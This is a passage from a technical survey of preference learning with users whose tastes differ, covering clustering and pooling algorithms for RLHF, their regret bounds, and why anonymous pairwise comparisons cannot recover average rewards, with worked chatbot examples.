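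The second algorithm, PF-EFVI, relies on differences between agents instead of deliberate exploration. Every agent acts greedily, and regret grows logarithmically in the number of episodes if the agents' rewards are diverse enough that their greedy policies, averaged over agents, visit every reachable state and take every action there with at least some fixed probability. In simulations with one or four agents, the agents never visited some state-action pairs and stopped improving while still far from optimal. With 16 or 64 agents they did about as well as PF-UCBVI, and with 128 they did better. A separate test with 64 agents confirmed that having many agents was not enough without diverse rewards. Agents with identical rewards visited the states very unevenly, while agents with independently drawn rewards covered them almost uniformly.

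## Borrowing data from similar users

With shared features, the system doesn't have to learn from each user what people care about in general, but each user must still supply enough comparisons to determine their own weights. The system can ask a user for fewer comparisons if it finds people with similar tastes and treats their comparisons as the user's own. This works as well as collecting more data from the user if everyone in the pool has exactly the same reward function. Otherwise, the system learns the pool's average taste, which may not match that of anyone in it.

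### Random error and bias

Suppose the chatbot needs to know how much more a user likes short answers than long ones, and the user is close to indifferent. The logistic slope is then about 1/4, and $n$ comparisons give an estimate with a mean squared error of about $4/n$. If the system pools $k$ such users with $n$ comparisons each, the error for one of them becomes about

$$\frac{4}{kn}+b^2,$$

where $b$ is the bias, the difference between that user's preference and the pool's average. (This example and the next are the author's.) With 25 users and 100 comparisons each, pooling reduces the error if $b$ is below about 0.2. With 10,000 comparisons each, it does so only if $b$ is below about 0.02. The same pool can therefore help a new user and harm an established one.

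The two kinds of error also add up differently over rounds. Suppose we lose $2/\sqrt t$ points to random error in round $t$ and 0.05 points to bias in every round. After 100 rounds, we have lost 37 points to random error and only 5 to bias. After 10,000 rounds the totals are 397 and 500, and after a million they are about 4,000 and 50,000. Random error averages out as later choices offset accidents in earlier ones, but the bias remains because more data from the same pool only bring the estimate closer to the wrong average.

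A small bias causes no loss on prompts where the response ranked best stays the same. If the margin between the two best responses varies smoothly from prompt to prompt, a bias of size $b$ changes the choice on a share of prompts roughly proportional to $b$, and the loss on each of those is roughly $b$. The average loss is then of order $b^2$. This is much less than $b$, but it is a fixed amount per round, so regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

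### Sorting the users in a fixed dataset

Fine-tuning a language model for every person may be impractical, so Park and colleagues also propose training one for each group of users. Their clustering algorithm starts with shared features already learned from everyone's data. It then looks for $M$ sets of weights and assigns each of the $u$ users to the set that makes that user's recorded choices most probable. It chooses the weights and assignments together to maximise the total log-likelihood.

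The bias in their theorem is the label discrepancy between a user and the user's group. This is the largest difference, over all candidate reward functions, between the expected log-likelihood of the user's choices and that of the group's choices. When everyone compares the same kinds of pairs, the definition simplifies, because $\log\sigma(z)-\log\sigma(-z)=z$:

$$\mathrm{disc}=\max_{r}\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(P_{\text{user}}(y\succ y')-P_{\text{group}}(y\succ y')\big)\big(r(y)-r(y')\big)\Big]\Big|.$$

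The discrepancy is at most the average difference in choice probabilities times the largest possible difference in reward. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and a user's choice probabilities differ from the group's by 5 percentage points, the discrepancy is at most 0.1.

With $n$ comparisons per user and $r$ shared features, Theorem 3.4 of Park and colleagues bounds the average suboptimality over users by a quantity of order

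$$\left(\frac{rM\log(n/r)+\log(M/\delta)}{n}+\frac{r\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}{un}+\overline{\mathrm{disc}}^{\,2}\right)^{1/4},$$

leaving out slope constants, the coverage coefficient and a smaller term. The first fraction is the random error in the groups' weights and rises with the number of groups. The second is the error in the shared features. The last term is the squared average discrepancy, which falls as smaller groups become more alike.

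The fourth root makes this a slow rate. The proof first shows that the loss in log-likelihood per comparison is of order $\sqrt{rM/n}$ plus the discrepancy. Log-likelihood curves around its maximum, so this loss is proportional to the square of the reward error. Taking a second square root gives a reward error of order $n^{-1/4}$, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ in the theorem for personal weights. Halving the random part of the bound therefore takes 16 times as many comparisons, rather than four times as many. The square root also increases the bias, since a discrepancy of 0.1 contributes about $\sqrt{0.1}\approx0.32$. Park and colleagues attribute the slow rate mainly to the need for a bound that holds for every possible assignment of users to groups.

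To see how the best number of groups depends on the data, suppose tastes vary along one dimension and splitting users into $M$ groups leaves an average discrepancy of $1/M$. The next table uses $r=5$, sets all constants to 1 and drops the terms for the shared features and for $\log(M/\delta)$.

| Comparisons per user | Best number of groups | Bound with that number | Bound with 1 group | Bound with 20 groups |
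|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 0.86 | 1.04 | 1.32 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.64 | 1.01 | 0.85 |
| 10,000 | 8 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| 100,000 | 16 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

When the discrepancy falls as $1/M$, the best number of groups grows like the cube root of $n$, up to logarithms, so it roughly doubles each time the data grow tenfold.

But the theorem does not show that grouping beats giving each user personal weights. Its random error contains $rM/n$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons from one user. The bound for personal weights has only $r/n$ in the corresponding place, and under a square root. Grouping should do better than this, since each group's $r$ weights are fitted to about $un/M$ comparisons. A sharper analysis might give an error of about $rM/(un)$ for the weights, plus about $(\log M)/n$ for working out which group a user belongs to. The printed bound has the right trade-off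 between noise and bias, but it leaves out the reduction in error from pooling users' comparisons.

The algorithm also omits pessimism, because a pessimistic version would need a confidence set for every way of sorting the users. The theorem therefore requires the data to cover every policy, not just the best one. In their experiment on summaries of Reddit posts, Park and colleagues took the five annotators with the most comparisons, trained on 5,373 comparisons from each, and sorted the five into two groups. With Llama 3 8B, the group reward models predicted held-out choices significantly better than a single reward model did. With that many comparisons each, though, these annotators needed other people's data less than most users would.

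### Pooling only with users who are certainly similar

*Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation* (Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2025) gives a later algorithm for fixed datasets that avoids the fourth root by linking users more selectively. The algorithm first estimates each user's weights from that user's comparisons alone, with a confidence interval around the estimate. It links two users only if the distance between their estimates, plus the widths of both intervals, is below a threshold $h$. It then pools a user's comparisons with those of directly linked users and chooses a policy pessimistically.

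When the data cover all $d$ directions about evenly, the suboptimality is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac d\lambda}\left(\frac1{\sqrt N}+h\sqrt{\eta}\right),$$

up to logarithms and slope constants. Here $N$ is the number of pooled comparisons, $\eta$ is the share that comes from users with different weights, and $\lambda$ measures how much the compared responses vary in the direction where they vary least. If $h$ is smaller than the distance between any two user types, the algorithm links only users of the same type and the bias disappears. Developers don't know that distance, however, and a lower threshold also leaves more users without partners.

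Suppose a user with 1,000 comparisons could join a pool of 25,000, a fifth of them from people whose weights differ from the user's by up to 0.1. Without the common factor, the bound is 0.032 for learning alone and 0.051 for pooling, so learning alone looks better. But the $\sqrt\eta$ factor probably overstates the harm from the mismatched data. If a fifth of the data are off by at most 0.1, the average is off by only about 0.02, which would lower the pooled figure to 0.026 and make pooling look better.

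Liu and colleagues emphasise that they assume nothing about coverage. Poor coverage still limits the algorithm, because the width of a user's interval depends on the direction that the user's data cover worst. If a thorough user has never compared answers with and without references, that user's interval stays wide in the direction of references. The algorithm then never links that user to anyone, even though other thorough users could supply the missing information. Users with few comparisons have the same problem, although they have the most to gain from borrowing.

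An extended version of the algorithm can fix this by asking for a few extra comparisons in the directions it knows least about. Liu and colleagues prove that when the existing data are weak in only a few directions, each new comparison can be worth up to $d$ old ones. They tested this version on synthetic data and Reddit summaries against one that picked the extra comparisons at random. After 500 extra comparisons, suboptimality was 58% lower with targeted selection than with random selection.

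### Finding the groups while people use the system

COLDB, short for Clustering of Linear Dueling Bandits, does the sorting online. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Online Clustering of Dueling Bandits*, assume that $u$ users belong to $M$ types, with identical weights within a type, and that the system recognises returning users but does not know their types. COLDB starts by linking every user to every other user. In each round it then takes these steps:

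1. A user arrives. COLDB collects everyone whom a chain of links connects to this user, and treats them as one group.
2. It fits a single set of weights to all the comparisons from this group.
3. It shows the response with the highest estimated reward, together with the rival that has the highest sum of estimated reward and confidence width.
4. The user picks one, and COLDB updates a separate estimate based only on this user's own comparisons.
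5. It cuts the link to any other user whose own estimate now lies further away than the uncertainty in the two estimates can explain.

The algorithm chooses responses using the group's estimate and uses each user's individual estimate to decide who belongs in the group. All users start in one group, as in ordinary RLHF, and the algorithm splits the group as evidence accumulates that their preferences differ.

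The regret bound has a term for finding the groups and a term for learning their rewards:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)\ \lesssim\ u\left(\frac{d}{\gamma^2\lambda g^2}+\frac1{\lambda^2}\right)\log T\ +\ \frac d\gamma\sqrt{MT}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is again the smallest logistic slope, $\lambda$ is a coverage constant no larger than $1/d$, and the separation gap $g$ is the smallest distance between the weights of any two types. The second term has the same order as the bound for known types.

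The first term follows from the rule for cutting links. After $t$ comparisons from a user, the error in that user's own estimate is about $\sqrt{d/(\lambda t)}/\gamma$. Telling two types apart requires errors well below $g$, which takes about $d/(\gamma^2\lambda g^2)$ comparisons from each user, times a logarithmic factor so that the result holds with high probability. Wang, Sun and colleagues assume that every user is equally likely to arrive in each round, so a given user arrives once in $u$ rounds on average and the whole process takes $u$ times as many rounds. They note that the result extends to uneven arrival if every user arrives with probability at least $p_{\min}$. The factor $u$ then becomes $1/p_{\min}$, which depends on the least frequent user.

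Suppose a system has 10,000 users in 20 groups and runs for 10 million rounds, or 1,000 per user. Once the groups are known, the main term is proportional to $\sqrt{20\times10^7}\approx14{,}000$. Learning separately for each user would give $\sqrt{10^4\times10^7}\approx316{,}000$, 22 times as much. But with $d=10$, $\lambda=0.1$ and a gap of 0.5, finding the groups takes about 8,000 comparisons per user, even with the slope factor and all other constants set to 1. That is 80 million rounds, eight times the number available. With the slope factor for rewards between −1 and 1, it takes about 590,000 comparisons per user. Halving the gap would roughly quadruple either number.

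Wang, Sun and colleagues simplify their bound to $(d/\gamma)\sqrt{MT}$ because $\log T$ becomes negligible next to $\sqrt T$ as $T$ grows, though with many users this can take a very long time. The search also requires a fairly good individual estimate for every user, which pooling was supposed to make unnecessary. The guarantee therefore shows that pooling can refine estimates that are already good, but not that it helps people who have made only a few comparisons.

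On the author's reading of the algorithm, grouping users through chains of links creates a further problem. COLDB's estimate for a user who has never arrived is infinitely uncertain, so it cannot cut any of that user's links. Because those links connect all the other users, one absent user would keep everyone in a single group, even if the system could tell all the active users apart perfectly.

Wang, Sun and colleagues simulated 200 users with 20 features and 20 candidate responses per round. COLDB had much lower regret than separate learners, and did better with two groups than with five. It also outperformed them in a test based on MovieLens film ratings, with 200 users and five groups. Both tests had far fewer users than the example.

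### Users who are only nearly alike

People in the same group rarely have identical tastes. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Online Clustering of Bandits with Misspecified User Models*, let each user's reward deviate from the group's linear reward by up to $\epsilon$. They study numerical ratings between 0 and 1 rather than comparisons. Their regret bound is of order

$$\epsilon\,T\sqrt{Md\log T}+d\sqrt{MT}\,\log T,$$

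and they prove that no algorithm can do better than order $\epsilon T\sqrt d$ in the worst case. A constant mismatch thus costs an amount proportional to the number of rounds, as in the example of the pool. With ten features and $\epsilon=0.05$, the first term overtakes the second after about 43,000 rounds, whatever the number of groups. The deviation $\epsilon$ also covers any failure of the linear model itself, so learning each user separately with the same features would not necessarily remove it.

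Their algorithm, RCLUMB, cuts links less readily than earlier methods because estimates can now differ even within a group. It also pools a user's data only with data from directly linked users, instead of following chains of links. If direct links can join people whose weights differ by up to $\zeta$, the people at either end of a ten-link chain may differ by up to $10\zeta$. With ten features and $\epsilon=0.05$, $\zeta$ is at least 0.45, so even a short chain could connect people with opposite tastes. Using only direct links also prevents an absent user from merging all the groups.

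### Users who come once

All these online guarantees need users who return many times. Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, tested methods on users who don't. In their benchmark, each of 350 students, simulated by a language model, asks a tutoring chatbot 24 questions and then leaves. For every question, the system picks two of six teaching styles, and the student chooses between the two answers. The scores below are the percentage of avoidable regret that each method removes, compared with showing random pairs.

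| Students | Learning each user alone | COLDB | CODuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight profiles, each shared by many students | 30 | 22 | 48 |
| 350 different combinations of traits | 27 | 38 | 44 |
| 350 different combinations, with personal quirks | 28 | 38 | 46 |

COLDB did worse than learning alone on the only set of students that contained true groups, but it helped on the two sets where no two students were exactly alike. This is probably because 24 comparisons are too few to separate the groups, so COLDB mostly learned an average taste, which is more useful when people have more in common. Showing everyone the same fixed pair of styles removed only 5% of the avoidable regret among the eight profiles, but 17% and 22% in the other two sets.

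Puech and colleagues' method, CODuel, learns from earlier students how preferences are distributed. It uses this distribution as a first guess about a new student and corrects it with the student's own choices, rather than treating other people's comparisons as the student's own. Modelling the population as a single bell curve worked as well as modelling several groups. Assuming one typical student with hardly any variation raised the avoidable regret by 9% to 30%, so the method needed an estimate of how much preferences vary as well as their average.

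CODuel uses this first guess only while it predicts earlier students' choices better than separate learning does. In a simulation where users had nothing in common, the full method did about as well as separate learning, but removing this check made avoidable regret 13% higher than with separate learning. The method is promising for brief visits, but Puech and colleagues offer no regret bound for it, whereas COLDB has guarantees for frequent visitors.

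### Disagreement as error

So far, every user has had a valid taste of their own. In another reading, there is one correct judgement and people who disagree with it are making mistakes. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, develop this second reading. In each of $K$ episodes, the system compares its own output with that of a fixed reference policy, and $M$ sources say which is better. The sources may be annotators, experts or other AI models. An imaginary ideal judge would prefer the system's output with probability $p_k^\star$ in episode $k$, while source $m$ does so with probability $p_k^m$. For every source, the total mismatch is at most $\omega$:

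$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big|p_k^m-p_k^\star\big|\ \le\ \omega.$$

Regret measures how much less often the ideal judge prefers the system's output than the best policy's. When the system has no environment dynamics to learn, as with a chatbot that gives single answers, Shi and colleagues prove an upper bound on regret of order $\sqrt{K/M}+\omega$, ignoring logarithms and the number of features. More sources reduce the random error but not the mismatch $\omega$, because all of them may err in the same direction.

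With 10,000 episodes and 25 sources, the random part is $\sqrt{10{,}000/25}=20$, so extra sources help noticeably only if $\omega$ is below about 20, an average mismatch of 0.2 percentage points per episode. A steady mismatch of 5 percentage points gives $\omega=500$. Using 2,500 sources instead of 25 would then reduce the random part from 20 to 2, but $\omega$ would still be 500.

The lower bound is of order $\max(\sqrt{K/M},\omega)$, and an example explains the $\omega$ term. Suppose the ideal judge prefers response A to the reference 55% of the time and response B to the reference 50% of the time, but every source picks at random, so the mismatch is at most 5 percentage points. The labels then contain no information about which response is better, so any learner chooses wrongly half the time on average and loses about 250 over 10,000 episodes. The upper bound doesn't fully match the lower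 bound because it multiplies $\omega$ by the number of features.

Ignoring the mismatch can be much worse. Shi and colleagues consider an optimistic learner that pools all labels and allows only for random noise. As data accumulate, its confidence set shrinks around a biased estimate and can exclude the truth, after which optimism keeps leading it to the wrong responses. In their worst case, regret is of order $\omega\sqrt K$, up to a maximum of $K$. At $\omega=20$ that is 2,000 instead of about 40. Their own algorithm prevents this by giving less weight to episodes where its estimate is very uncertain, because a biased label could move the estimate furthest there.

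The algorithm needs an upper limit on $\omega$ in advance. Shi and colleagues suggest $\sqrt{K/M}$ as a default, which is 20 in the example. With that limit, the guarantee does not hold if the true mismatch is 500. A limit of 500 would be safe, but the guarantee would then be no better than about 500 even if the sources were nearly perfect.

The choice of ideal judge matters more than any of these numbers. Suppose the chatbot's designers choose a brief user, who prefers the short answer to the long one 88% of the time. A thorough user does so about 2% of the time, a mismatch of 86 percentage points. If every episode compares these two answers, $\omega$ is about 8,600 out of a possible 10,000, and the bound guarantees almost nothing. The regret also leaves out whatever thorough users lose, because their preferences count only as errors. Shi and colleagues recognise that disagreement can be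 genuine, and leave populations with several valid objectives to future work.

We cannot tell from the comparisons whether a disagreement reflects different preferences or error, because a person who likes long answers and a judge with a steady bias towards them make the same choices. Treating disagreement as error is reasonable when there is a standard independent of taste, as when annotators judge whether an explanation of vaccines is accurate, but there is no such standard for how long the explanation should be.

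## What comparisons reveal when nobody records who made them

Ordinary RLHF pools everyone's comparisons without recording who made them or which came from the same person. Without this information, some errors remain no matter how many comparisons developers collect.

The chatbot with 60% brief and 40% thorough users shows how this happens. Suppose it must give everyone the same answer. The long answer is better on average, with a reward of 1.6 against 1.2. But brief users pick the short answer 88% of the time and thorough users pick it 2% of the time, so it wins $0.6\times0.88+0.4\times0.02=53.6\%$ of the anonymous comparisons. Training reproduces this figure exactly by putting the short answer ahead by $\log(0.536/0.464)\approx0.14$ points. The policy then gives everyone the short answer and loses 0.4 points per prompt against the best common policy, although the estimate contains no statistical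 error at all. (The chatbot calculations in this section are the author's.)

The choice of answer matters twice as much to thorough users, but they already pick the long one 98% of the time, so the extra strength of their preference hardly shows in the data.

### A mixture of Bradley-Terry users is not a Bradley-Terry user

With only two answers, one imaginary user can always reproduce the population's choices. With three, this usually fails. Let $\lambda(y,y')=\log\big(P(y\succ y')/P(y'\succ y)\big)$ be the log-odds of preferring $y$ to $y'$. For a single Bradley-Terry user the log-odds equal the difference in reward, so they must add up:

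$$\lambda(\text{long},\text{short})=\lambda(\text{long},\text{medium})+\lambda(\text{medium},\text{short}).$$

Now add the medium-length answer from the first section, worth 1.5 to brief users and 3 to thorough ones.

| Comparison | Brief users | Thorough users | Everyone | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium preferred to short | 38% | 95% | 60.8% | 0.44 |
| Long preferred to medium | 18% | 73% | 40.2% | −0.40 |
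| Long preferred to short | 12% | 98% | 46.4% | −0.14 |

The first two log-odds add up to 0.04, but the third is −0.14, so no single reward function can produce all three percentages. This proves that a mixture of Bradley-Terry users need not be a Bradley-Terry user. The log-odds don't add up because pooling averages probabilities, and the logistic function that links them to rewards is nonlinear.

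*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) generalises this check into a measure that is zero exactly when some reward function fits the preferences. Preferences that pass the check can still lead to a bad policy. With only the short and long answers, there is no triangle to check, so the fit is perfect, but the policy still picks the worse answer.

### Why the average reward is out of reach

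In a hypothetical second population, everyone is alike and prefers the short answer by 0.14 points. These users choose the short answer 53.6% of the time, as do the chatbot's users. However, the short answer has the higher average reward in this uniform population, while the long answer does among the chatbot's mixed users. Any method that uses only anonymous comparisons must rank the answers the same way for both populations, so its ranking is wrong for one of them.

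In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved a result of this kind for users who always choose the response they like better. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang extended it to Bradley-Terry users, and Shirali and colleagues to any continuous model of choice. One of Shirali and colleagues' proofs shrinks a population to a share $1/\gamma$ of its former size, multiplies its rewards by $\gamma$, and fills the remaining places with users who are indifferent between all responses. The average rewards stay the same, but the comparisons approach coin flips as $\gamma$ grows. By the author's estimate, detecting a win rate that differs from one half by about $1/(2\gamma)$ takes on the order of $\gamma^2$ comparisons. Therefore, no sample size that depends only on the average rewards can be enough.

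The dilution proof shows that there is no upper limit on the number of comparisons needed, and the proof using two chatbot populations shows that sometimes even unlimited data do not help.

This problem also comes from the curvature of the choice model. If the probability of choosing a response rose linearly with the difference in reward, the overall win rate would reveal the average difference. Bradley-Terry choices lack this property, but *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) points to an older voting model that has it, in which people vote for an option with a probability equal to its value to them.

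Extra assumptions can remove the ambiguity. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) replace the usual training loss with a classification loss and prove that, under assumptions they call mild, their method recovers the ordering by average reward. In simulations, disagreement with the population's true preferences fell from 12% under standard RLHF to 8%. But these assumptions must exclude at least one of the two chatbot populations, because a classification loss rewards predicting the answer most people choose, which for the chatbot is the short one.

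### What standard training finds instead

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that ordinary reward training ranks responses by their Borda count, the average chance that a response is preferred to a randomly drawn alternative. Let $D(y')$ be the probability of drawing $y'$ as the alternative. Then

$$B(y)=\sum_{y'}D(y')\,P(y\succ y').$$

The proof takes one step. Assume that both responses in a pair come independently from $D$ and that the fitted reward $\hat r$ can take any value for any response. At the minimum of the training loss, the derivative with respect to each $\hat r(y)$ is zero, which gives

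$$\sum_{y'}D(y')\,\sigma\big(\hat r(y)-\hat r(y')\big)=B(y).$$

The left side is the same increasing function of $\hat r(y)$ for every response, so a response with a higher Borda count always gets a higher fitted reward. Shirali and colleagues prove a matching result for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without fitting a separate reward function. Under DPO, responses with higher Borda counts gain more probability relative to the starting model.

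If everyone shares one Bradley-Terry reward function, the Borda count ranks responses correctly. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) shows that training then recovers the annotator's reward function up to a constant. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, even when users differ, the ranking matches the average reward if users' deviations from that average are independent and identically distributed across responses, and their distribution meets a mild condition. The chatbot users' deviations are not independent, because a user who likes the long answer more than average also likes the short one less.

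If users always choose the response they prefer, a response's Borda count is the share of alternatives it beats for each user, averaged over all users. It ignores how strongly users feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a hypothetical chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training therefore makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps the majority slightly but greatly harms the students who need it. They add that ignoring the strength of preferences can also be useful, since catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

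Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the Borda ranking can differ from the ranking by average reward even when the majority prefers the response with the higher average in every pair, so the problem is not only that majorities outvote minorities.

### A middling answer that wins by a hair

In the summary-length example from the first section, one type gives a long summary a reward of 4, another gives a short summary 4, and all three equally common types give a medium summary 1. All other rewards are 0. Medium has the lowest average reward, but its chance of beating a short summary is

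$$\tfrac13\big[\sigma(1)+\sigma(-3)+\sigma(1)\big]\approx0.503,$$

and its chance of beating a long one is the same. Long and short summaries tie with each other, so medium has the highest Borda count. Shirali and colleagues call this effect mediocrity promotion. Two of the three types mildly prefer medium to short, and under the logistic function their two mild preferences slightly outweigh one strong preference the other way.

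In this example, more data make the policy worse. With few comparisons, the 50.3% is indistinguishable from a coin flip, so training picks one of the three lengths almost at random and earns about 1.22 on average. It takes roughly 25,000 comparisons of one pair before the standard error falls to the size of medium's advantage. With unlimited data, training always picks medium and earns 1. (These figures are the author's.)

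### When the choice of alternatives picks the winner

The distribution $D$ appears in the Borda count but not in the average reward. Developers can therefore change which response wins by changing what they show people, even if nobody's preferences change. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of user.

| Response | Reward for type A | Reward for type B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
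| $y_1$ | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| $y_2$ | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| $y_3$ | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In direct comparisons, $y_2$ beats $y_1$ 50.2% of the time. Against $y_3$, however, $y_1$ wins 57% of the time and $y_2$ only 52%. If $y_3$ makes up 2% of the sampled responses and the other two appear equally often, $y_2$ has the highest Borda count. At 4%, $y_1$ does. The reported crossover is at about 3.7%. Collecting more comparisons from the same distribution cannot correct the ranking, because every response is already well covered.

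Noisier choices can help the Borda count follow the average reward more closely, because the logistic function is closer to a straight line over small differences. When Shirali and colleagues sample the three responses equally often, $y_1$ wins. If they then halve the effect of reward differences on people's choices, $y_2$ wins.

Shirali and colleagues look for the same effects in Pew Research Center surveys of American adults. They treat the answer options as responses, divide people by political leaning, and estimate each group's rewards from how often it chose each option. In one survey, 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. With uniform sampling, the Borda count ranks "not too likely" first, although it is each group's second or third choice. The average reward ranks "not at all likely" first. Shifting a fifth of the sampling probability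 between options changes the Borda winner.

Across 1,519 questions from 19 surveys, a change in sampling could alter the Borda ranking in 306 cases and the top option in 136. In half the cases where the ranking could change, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough. But the two rankings agreed on most questions, probably because the groups gave similar answers. The estimates also assume that everyone in a political group has the same rewards, which is a smaller-scale version of the assumption being criticised. The surveys show that the problem can occur with realistic distributions of opinion, but they are weak evidence of how often it occurs with chatbot responses.

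### Asking the same person twice

How much must developers record to do better? Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, answer this for a single pair of responses. They define a user's leaning as the chance of choosing one response minus the chance of choosing the other, and describe a population with three numbers:

- $\mu$ is the average leaning.
- $\tau$ is the variance of the leaning between users, which measures lasting disagreement.
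- $\alpha$ is the share of answers that would be neither response, such as a tie or a refusal, if the form allowed it.

They assume that people forced to choose in such cases flip a fair coin. Anonymous choices then determine only $\mu$. Any values of $\alpha$ and $\tau$ with $\alpha\le1-|\mu|$ and $\tau\le1-\alpha-\mu^2$ fit the data equally well. An even split could come from people who all choose erratically, from two camps with fixed and opposite tastes, or from people who don't care.

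Some methods still look for disagreement in anonymous data. Siththaranjan and colleagues fit a distribution of rewards to each response instead of a single number. They tested this on a dataset in which some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The responses themselves explained 0.89 of the variation in reward for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined. The method therefore detected that the labels conflicted, but it could not establish why, because the spread of the fitted distributions reflects random error as well as differences in standards, and the size of that spread depends on the distribution's assumed shape.

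Asking people the same question twice separates lasting disagreement from noise. Saravanan and colleagues show that $\tau$ equals the covariance between a person's two answers, coded as 1 and −1. Equivalently,

$$\Pr(\text{two people disagree})-\Pr(\text{one person's two answers disagree})=\frac{\tau}{2}.$$

Two randomly chosen chatbot users disagree about the short and long answers 49.7% of the time, while one user asked twice changes their choice only 14% of the time. In the uniform population, both figures would be 49.7%. Asking the same user twice therefore distinguishes the two populations, which anonymous data could not do. The formula assumes that a person's two choices are independent given that person's tastes. If people remember their first choice and repeat it, random choices will look like firm preferences.

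Even so, $\tau$ does not determine the average reward. If $p$ is a user's chance of choosing the long answer, the average difference in reward is the mean of $\log(p/(1-p))$ over users. With $j$ answers per user to the same question, the data reveal only the means of $p,p^2,\dots,p^j$. Different populations can share these means and still have different average rewards, so no fixed number of repeats is enough for every population. If there are only two types, three answers per user are enough. (This argument is the author's.)

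Shirali and colleagues use paired labels to get an approximation. Let $\bar\Delta$ be the average difference in reward between two responses and $V$ its variance across users. A Taylor expansion of the logistic function gives

$$P(y\succ y')\approx\sigma(\bar\Delta)+\tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,V.$$

DPO omits the last term. No standard estimator can learn $V$ from anonymous data, but two labels from the same person provide an estimate of it. The two labels can be for different prompts if a model trained on them generalises well enough to predict how one person would answer the same question twice. In a small simulation with three types of user, DPO favoured a compromise that the best policy avoided, and the correction moved the policy towards the right responses.

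For the chatbot, the correction also ranks the answers in the right order, with the long one ahead of the short one, but it puts the gap at about 1.4 points instead of the true 0.4. The expansion works best when users differ little, and here their reward differences are 4 and −2.

### Letting people decline to choose

An option to abstain reveals $\alpha$ directly, along with $\mu$, but not $\tau$, so developers need both abstentions and repeated questions to determine all three numbers. Saravanan and colleagues suggest a different response to each situation: averaging away the noise when people merely choose erratically, personalising when their tastes differ, and asking for more information or abstaining when many people have no preference between the responses.

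Their guarantee of choosing correctly between these actions requires many labels for each pair of responses. If $\tau$ and $\alpha$ are each at least 0.1 from the thresholds, 95% confidence for a single pair requires about 61,000 anonymous labels, 15,000 repeated pairs and 960 labels with an option to abstain, by the author's arithmetic. In their synthetic tests, 512 anonymous labels and at most 64 of each other kind were enough for reliable choices, so the bound is very conservative. Even the amounts used in the tests are far more than developers usually collect for one pair of responses, so in practice developers would have to combine evidence from similar prompts, which the theory does not cover.

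### Labels from every type

Recording each annotator's type solves the identification problem, because developers can then fit a reward function to each type and average the results. Shirali and colleagues ask whether a direct method such as DPO can avoid fitting separate reward functions. They assume that there are $M$ equally common types and that each pair has one label from each type.

This is possible with the unanimous labels. Let $\Delta_m$ be type $m$'s reward for $y_2$ minus its reward for $y_1$. Under the Bradley-Terry model,

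$$\frac{\Pr(\text{all choose }y_2)}{\Pr(\text{all choose }y_1)}=\prod_{m=1}^M e^{\Delta_m}=e^{M\bar\Delta},$$

so taking the logarithm and dividing by $M$ gives the average difference exactly. Suppose brief and thorough users are equally common. Both choose the long answer 11.7% of the time, and both choose the short one 1.6% of the time. The ratio is $e^2$, which gives the correct average advantage of 1 point for the long answer. But the method discards the other 87% of the data. With ten types who are all nearly indifferent, it would discard about 99.8%.

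Shirali and colleagues then prove that with more than three types, no consistent direct loss can use the discarded labels. A loss is direct if it depends on the prompt and responses only through the policy and the starting model. A shortened version of their proof follows.

Let $h$ be the difference in reward that the policy implies. A consistent loss must reach its minimum at $h=\bar\Delta$ for every possible set of choice probabilities. Consider two types, $a$ and $b$, and let the other types become almost certain of their choices, with some on each side and their reward differences adding up to zero. The only label patterns that still occur are the four combinations of choices by $a$ and $b$. Let $p$ and $q$ be the odds that $a$ and $b$ choose $y_2$. Let $g_{ij}$ be the slope of the loss in $h$ when their labels are $i$ and $j$, where 1 stands for $y_2$. The slope at the minimum must average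 to zero, so

$$g_{00}+p\,g_{10}+q\,g_{01}+pq\,g_{11}=0.$$

The minimum is at $h=\log(pq)/M$, so the four slopes depend only on the product $pq$. Hold that product at a constant $c$ and vary $p$:

$$\big(g_{00}+c\,g_{11}\big)+p\,g_{10}+\frac cp\,g_{01}=0\quad\text{for every }p>0.$$

This can hold only if $g_{10}=g_{01}=0$, so the loss does not depend on the policy when at least two types choose each response. When one type disagrees with all the others, we vary only one of the others. By the same kind of equation, the slope for this pattern is a multiple of the slope for a pattern with at least two types on each side. We have already shown that slope is zero, so only unanimous labels can affect the policy.

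In an experiment with Llama-3-8B and three simulated user types who preferred different lengths, DPO on anonymous labels agreed with the average reward on 67.4% of test pairs, and the loss based on unanimous labels agreed on 71.7%. This comparison favours the unanimous method because Shirali and colleagues kept drawing labels for each pair until all three types agreed. Both methods trained on the same number of pairs, but the unanimous method needed many more labels. They suggest that fitting separate reward functions is more practical, although it requires training and storing a model for each type.

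### When there are only a few types

The impossibility results allow any mixture of users. Anonymous data can be much more informative if developers know that there are exactly two Bradley-Terry types. *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that the win rates for all pairs among at least five responses determine both types' rewards and their shares, except for a measure-zero set of populations. The number five is plausible because five responses give ten win rates for nine unknowns, while four give only six for seven.

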